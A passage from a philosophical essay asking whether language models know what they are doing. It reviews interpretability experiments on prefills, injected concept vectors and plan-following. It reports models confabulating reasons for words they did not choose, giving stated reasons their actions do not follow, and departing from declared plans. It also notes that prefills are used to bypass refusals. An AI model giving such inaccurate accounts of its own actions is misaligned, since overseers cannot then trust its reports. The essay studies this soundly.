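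A defender can correctly say that only the passes during the reply lead to new text, but this is a fact about when the program uses the sampler. Likewise, the grocer who delivered whatever was on the detective's list didn't change what the detective knew. A better answer is that trained models treat their own turn differently, as Tsui and Chen and colleagues found when they moved an error from one turn to another. But this answer appeals to something besides the skill, as does Schwenkler's account of practical knowledge.

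### Writing "Paris"

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and that it knows, tacitly or in some stronger sense, that Paris is the capital of France. Suppose also that this knowledge causes it to write "Paris", and does so because of its content. It still doesn't follow that the model knows it is writing "Paris". Its knowledge is speculative, because it is knowledge of a fact about France that was true before anybody built a language model.

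Knowledge of a subject and knowledge of what one is writing can each exist without the other. If a user asks for a French city that isn't the capital, the same knowledge about France helps the model write "Lyon". If the user asks it to copy the third word in a list, it may write "Paris" without using anything it has learned about France. A quiz contestant who writes "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is wrong about Australia but knows what she is writing.

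People's knowledge also causes things that it isn't knowledge of. A man who realizes that his wife has caught him lying may blush because of what he knows. He might not have blushed if he had known something else, but he may need a mirror to find out that his face is red. His knowledge causes the blush without being knowledge of it, so it isn't, in Aquinas's phrase, "the cause of what it understands". In the same way, the model's knowledge about France causes it to write "Paris" but isn't knowledge of what it is writing.

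Much of the best evidence that language models know things is of this kind. Yildirim and Paul rely heavily on a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It saw only lists of moves from more than a million random games. Yet researchers could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and when they altered this representation, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. So the model's representation of the board affects its moves because of how it represents the board, which can't be said of the soprano's words. But it represents a position that earlier moves have produced. Since the training games were random, nothing in them would have taught the model to play one move for the sake of another.

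Practical knowledge would need a single state that is both knowledge and about the model's next word. The link between France and Paris may well be knowledge, but it isn't about the next word. The output distribution is about the next word, if it is about anything, since it assigns a probability to it. But as the rack of dice shows, having that distribution isn't enough for knowing anything.

Yildirim and Paul describe a better candidate, suggesting that a model infers what task a text presents and that this inference shapes its predictions. For example, the abbreviation "TL;DR" signals that a summary comes next. A state that represents the coming words as a summary, and makes them one, would be about the output and also help to cause it. It would also supply a description of the output above the level of the token, as the features for giving opposites seem to do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

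Such a state is still not obviously knowledge of what the model is doing. The model may represent only that a summary comes next, as it would when reading an article that someone else had summarized. Knowing what someone has asked for is also different from knowing what one is doing about it. A person who reads "TL;DR" at the foot of a long email knows that the sender wants a summary, but may decide not to write one.

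### Who would be doing the knowing?

All of this assumes that there is something in or around a language model that could know things. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject that assumption in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Only the people who make and use these tools have the knowledge. They think a language model is another tool, which its makers designed to seem like someone. It performs its users' tasks, not its own, and strictly speaking it doesn't do anything. If they are right, the model has no practical knowledge, because it does nothing that it could know about.

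Goddu and her coauthors argue partly that a model of something doesn't become the thing it models. That is true of weather models, which produce no rain, but a working model of an adding machine does add. So the argument depends on whether knowing is more like rain or more like addition, which is what the two sides disagree about. The comparison with a map also fits some systems better than others. A map does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas a model repairing a program can go on editing files and running tests for hours after its user has left. Goddu and her coauthors could answer that a washing machine also runs by itself, and they would be right that running unattended isn't enough for knowledge. But the model can also correct its work when a test fails, whereas a washing machine doesn't rewash shirts that come out dirty.

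Goddu and colleagues' other main argument is that no amount of prediction could supply the idea of making something happen, which children develop from their own and other people's purposeful actions. Someone watching colored lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can predict that green comes after red without any idea that a traffic light outside is producing the colors, or of what would change them. Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists use for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

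Yildirim and Paul can reply that three repeating colors are too simple a case. Predicting them requires no knowledge of traffic lights, but the Othello model had to predict a much harder sequence, and it came to represent the board behind the moves. They acknowledge that Othello has only 64 squares, each with its own token, and that the model saw an enormous number of games for such a small world. The evidence they had from ordinary language was weaker. One study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how similar color words were in a model's embeddings and how similar the colors look to people. They admit that it takes a "leap of faith" to suppose that models recover the causal structure of the world from text, and they expect most of what models know to resemble skill at translation, with only a partial grasp of what the words are about.

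Reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument about prediction. Developers now train models by having them write and run programs and rewarding them when the programs work. The models are therefore trained on the results of their own output, at least as much as the rat with the lever is. Goddu and her coauthors can still give the good answer that the rat wants the food. They tie knowledge to creatures that need things and act to get them, whereas a reward in training is only a number. But this answer gives up the claim about prediction and relies entirely on needs. It is much less clear that someone must have needs of her own at stake in what she is doing to know that she is doing it.

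Yildirim and Paul suggest that AI has produced a kind of knowledge different from people's, which we can recognize by what a system can do and which may include ordinary knowledge to a greater or lesser degree. This is a sensible way to talk about what models know about France or Othello. It helps less with practical knowledge, which has to belong to the one who acts, because an ability can be the same whoever exercises it.

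Performing other people's tasks doesn't rule out practical knowledge. A translator working through food labels she doesn't care about still knows that she is translating. She would also know the difference between translating a label into German and watching a colleague translate it, even if they both wrote the same words. A model that represented "this is a translation" in the same way whether it was reading the German or writing it would have no counterpart to that difference, however well it translated.

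## What experiments show about models' knowledge of what they meant to say

A translator can tell a sentence she wrote from one that a colleague slipped into her draft, even one she would happily have written herself. Researchers can put a language model in a similar position with a prefill, text placed in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to test whether models can tell what they meant to say. The tests, which first appeared in October 2025, covered nine of Anthropic's Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.1.

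### A word the model didn't choose

In each trial, a user shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks it to answer immediately with the word it thinks of. The experimenter prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

The models usually answer that it was an accident. This proves little by itself. Anyone who read the conversation would find "bread" a strange response to a clock, and Anthropic trains its models to resist prefills because people use them to get around refusals.

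Lindsey therefore changed the model's activations without changing the text. He recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a list of other words. The difference, called a concept vector, represents bread. He added this vector to the activations at the sentence the model had read. This made the model more likely to answer that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one trial it went on to call its own reason bizarre and retract the claim, but Lindsey still counted the trial as one in which the model accepted the word as its own.

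He tested 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, injecting the vector at five strengths and at layers throughout the network. For comparison, he added no vector in some trials and the vector for a different word in others. The model accepted the word as intended more often with the matching vector than with either alternative. Adding the matching vector only at the follow-up question, after the prefill, had no similar effect. So the vector has to be there before the word appears, and it doesn't simply make the model more willing to say it meant "bread".

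In Opus 4.1, injections worked best slightly over halfway through the layers. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many older models showed smaller ones. The small effects are weak evidence because Lindsey compared the models by their best results over all strengths and layers. The best of many noisy results tends to be above zero even when there is no real effect.

### Rereading or remembering

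Lindsey describes two ways a model could answer the question. It could reread the conversation, work out what it would have said, and compare that with "bread". Or it could consult a state it computed before the answer, which later passes can access through the key-value cache. Similarly, someone asked whether she meant to write a certain word might judge whether it sounds like her, or remember what she had been about to write.

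The text was identical in every condition, so the model can't have been relying on the text alone. But it might still have been working out its answer afresh. The vector was added to the sentence about the clock, so when the model attended to that sentence, it picked up a representation of bread along with the clock. It could then infer that the sentence would have made it think of bread. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, which shows that the injection hadn't overwritten the words, but it could still have added an association with bread.

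Another of Lindsey's results casts doubt on whether the model consults the state that would have produced its answer. In a companion experiment, he made the same request but let the model answer itself with the vector injected. He checked whether it named something related to the injected word and could also copy the sentence. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the network, but injections at that layer didn't make it accept a prefilled word as intended. If the model checked what it had been about to say, the injections that were best at making it say a word should also have been good at making it accept that word as intended. The check may instead use something from an earlier stage, closer to what the sentence brought to mind than to what the model was going to write.

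Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested for an intention that nobody had injected. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting, and made similar requests about seven other subjects, such as sports and philosophers. Across 50 runs of each request, the chat model's choices were much more concentrated than the pretrained model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before it writes the first token. The choices alone don't show this, because an outcome can be highly predictable without any prior commitment, as with a loaded die.

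They then had the model answer such a request and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. If it had written freely about pizza, for example, it correctly reported no prefill, but it reported one after the researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those for "Describe haggis". Such swaps caused this mistake in all eight subjects, though the timing that worked varied. They could also make the model miss a real prefill. In five subjects, the model correctly judged its opening to be a prefill, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the researchers swapped in a request that matched the prefill, that probability fell to 0.16 in one subject and below 0.01 in the others.

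Asvin G. and Lindsey take this to mean that the model stores its intention at the tokens of the user's request and compares its answer with it. But the replacement came from a request that names haggis. An essay on pizza that follows "Describe haggis" gives any reader, including the model, good reason to suspect interference, whether or not the model ever intended anything. The swap also worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, so what the model consulted can't have been what produced the answer.

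The same study provides better evidence that models treat their own writing differently from other people's. Five chat models each answered the same 20 questions, then read all five sets of answers. Every model's output distributions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The pretrained Llama showed no such difference. In the chat model, the patterns that track the surprise of the latest token also pointed in almost unrelated directions depending on whether that model or another had written the Assistant's turns.

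This partly corresponds to the translator's sense that she is translating and not watching a colleague do it. But it may only be familiarity, since a model's own text is the text it predicts best. A person can likewise find her old diary easy to continue without remembering that she wrote it. A model might also recognize its own style. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models rephrased passages in their own style while keeping the content, which helps to separate these clues.

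### Right about the intention, wrong about the action

Even if Opus 4.1 does consult an earlier intention when it answers that it meant to say "bread", its answer is still false, or at least misleading. The experimenter chose the word and would have written it whatever was in the activations, so the injected state matches the word but didn't cause it.

A woman might be about to press a button when someone takes her hand and pushes her finger onto it. If she says "I meant to do that", she is right about her intention, but she didn't press the button. Anscombe's agent is supposed to know what she is doing, not just what she intends. The model's report follows its inner state rather than the word's real origin, so it doesn't show whether the model produced the word or only intended to. In ordinary conversation the report would still be reliable, because the state that favors "bread" would usually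 be what led to "bread". A shopping list is a reliable guide to what is in someone's basket for the same reason, since people usually buy what they list.

Even a correct report might not express practical knowledge. If the model looks up a stored state and describes it, the state was there whether or not the model looked. That is speculative knowledge with an object inside the model, much like the "seeing eye in the middle of the acting" that Anscombe thought philosophers had invented.

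A defender can reply that the question comes after the fact, so any answer has to look back. Someone who is asked whether she meant to leave the door open this morning has to remember, and her memory can be good evidence that she knew what she was doing at the time. This is fair, but the prefill experiment can't provide such evidence, because the experimenter wrote the word in every trial and the model had no action of its own to know about.

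### Injected thoughts

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, the user tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The question doesn't concern anything the model has said. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported an injection and named the right concept before mentioning that concept in any other way, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

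At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the ordinary Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Explaining the setup to the model also mattered a good deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

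The requirement that the report not depend on the model's output resembles Anscombe's "knowledge without observation", but it covers only the negative half of her idea. A person can know without observation that a tune is stuck in her head, but having it there isn't something she is doing. An injected thought is similar because it happens to the model.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something a model could be said to do, which is to think about a word when told to. He told models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the concept vector for that word. In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word. Even when it was told not to, the match was usually above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about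 the word had nearly the same effect as telling the model to do it. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to write about them.

So instructions can control what a model represents while it writes something else, perhaps as a person can hum in her head while she types. But Lindsey didn't ask the models whether they were thinking about aquariums, and he points out that this control may not require a model to be aware of what it is representing.

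### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

To know what one is doing, one has to know it under some description. Lederman and Mahowald's (2026) *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the models often detected an injection but couldn't identify the concept. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the trials with a coherent answer, but its rate of correct identification never exceeded 13.9%. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect related mistakes, as when someone who can't quite remember "trumpet" says "trombone".

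The researchers also replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This raised correct identification more than it raised detection at every layer. The models seem to detect a disturbance in one way and name it in another.

At many layers, injecting a thought into Qwen made it as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so some of its apparent detection isn't specific to its own state. Even at a layer where it did distinguish the two, it sometimes agreed that it felt as though it had hands (29% of the time) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3%). It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it agreed to either claim, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains.

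*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma 3 27B answers when asked whether a concept has been injected into its activations. One group of features promotes the answer "no" by default. Injected vectors of many kinds activate other features, which suppress the first group and let the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division between detecting a change and identifying it in three smaller models. Each model had to say which of ten tokens, if any, the researchers had altered. One set of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it chose.

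The mechanism seems to come from training after pretraining. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through each stage of training. It still couldn't tell whether there had been an injection after learning to imitate good answers, but it began to after preference training, in which it learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better. When the researchers shuffled the preferences, the ability almost vanished. Training can also hide the ability. After the researchers removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%.

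But a pretrained model can do well on a different task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which it was. With the best settings, the pretrained OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by guessing. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the alteration leaves an obvious trace. A simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the activations 37.2% of the time before any training, and 98.3% of the time early in pretraining, when the model itself was still guessing. A model can learn to report this trace without being able to report much else about itself.

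Unlike these detection results, the effect in Lindsey's prefill experiment depends on content, since a vector for the wrong word didn't work as well. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the model's turn with what earlier activations predicted. That would explain how the model detects whether the two match, but it wouldn't require the model to represent the earlier state as an intention.

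### Less confident, or better informed?

A model could say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" without detecting anything. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post with experiments on 14 open models, argues that injections make a model less sure of everything. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, a model normally gives "no" a much higher logit than "yes". If an injection pushes the two logits closer together, the model will answer "yes" more often. The injection also stays active while the model writes, which makes the model more likely to name the injected concept next.

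Lindsey had tried to rule this out with unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to those. The post replies that counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 4 relative to "no". If the difference was −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too little to notice by counting answers. If the difference was −2, the same shift raises the probability from 12% to 88%. The difference is surely more negative when a model is asked whether the Earth is flat than when it is asked whether someone has tampered with its activations.

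Averaged over the 14 models, injections shifted the logits about as much for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" as for the question about injected thoughts. In another test, the models were no more likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was something unrelated, such as masquerades. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection has little to do with content. In the first test, however, individual models differed widely from the average in both directions, and the results were mixed when the post reversed the questions so that the right answer was "yes". The post also didn't test the Claude models.

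Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoid part of the problem. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so any effect on the answer had to come through the cache. One of the researchers made this point in reply to the blog post, adding that an injection that is still active introduces a lot of noise. They then gave the model nine concepts to choose from. With the best prompt, its leanings near the last layers carried about half of the information needed to pick the right one every time. It was almost perfect for "programming" but never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept left in the cache might raise the probability of its own name without the model recognizing it as an injection, just as a word earlier in a text makes related words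 more likely.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, that carry information forward in a running memory. They could often name an injected word, but only after the researchers had written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for them.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment. With a plain question, injections raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, injections raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. But in Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

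The document may have helped Qwen express something it had already registered. There is some evidence for this, since the "yes" signal was strong a few layers before the end of the network and then weakened. But people can say that they are opening a window without first reading an argument that self-knowledge exists. If a model's reports about itself depend this much on what it has just read, we can learn little from its claims or denials about what it has registered.

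### Whether models do what they said they would

A stated plan is a better test of practical knowledge than a question about the past, because the model can then carry out the plan. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker and wrote down a decision, such as "call" or "raise", before acting. The action contradicted the decision only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models wrote a plan before bidding in auctions. When the plan named an amount, the bid differed from it by an average of 28 to 82 cents, depending on the model.

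These models clearly do what they write they will do, but the action comes so soon after the decision that they hardly need to do more than repeat it. Wang also found that the decision often didn't follow from the reasons. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and restated a rule to raise if the chance was above about 22%. It then decided to call because the hand was only of "marginal strength". In 99.5% of the 218 decisions like this, Haiku was more cautious than its rule. Anscombe thought that an agent's answer to "Why?" shows what she is doing intentionally. Haiku's rule was an answer of that kind, but something else determined what it did. The problem halved when Haiku was told to apply the rule mechanically, so the caution wasn't due to an inability to compare two numbers.

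Longer plans are harder to keep. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models tasks in web browsing, programming and a simulated household. Each model wrote a plan, then worked step by step with the plan in view. The researchers counted a plan as kept if the model carried out all the checkable steps in the stated order, even if it added others. The models kept between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the type of task. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept 84.5% of its shortest plans but only about a quarter of those with more than ten steps.

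Abandoning a plan is sometimes reasonable, as when a shopper who meant to buy butter finds that the shop has none. But success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when a program made the models follow their chosen type of plan. This suggests that many of the departures weren't improvements, although some of the gain may have come from trying several plans and keeping the best result.

Even when a model keeps its plan, the plan may not guide its action, since something else could produce both. To find out, researchers have to change the plan. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports such an experiment in simple grid worlds. The researchers gave a model reasoning taken from a different decision and made it choose an action, and the action followed the transplanted reasoning. Changing the activations during the reasoning gave them much less control. So written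 reasoning can direct what a model does, and it seems to do so more effectively than the internal states they tried to alter.

This guidance was missing from the prefill experiment, where the state the model reported had no effect on the word. But the transplanted reasoning guided the model even though it came from another decision, so it didn't have to be the model's own reasoning about what it was doing. Anscombe's shopper could also follow a list that a stranger had put in his pocket, though he would probably stop at an item like tackle for catching sharks. A closer test of practical knowledge would be to change one step of a plan the model had made and see whether it restored the original step or carried out the new one.
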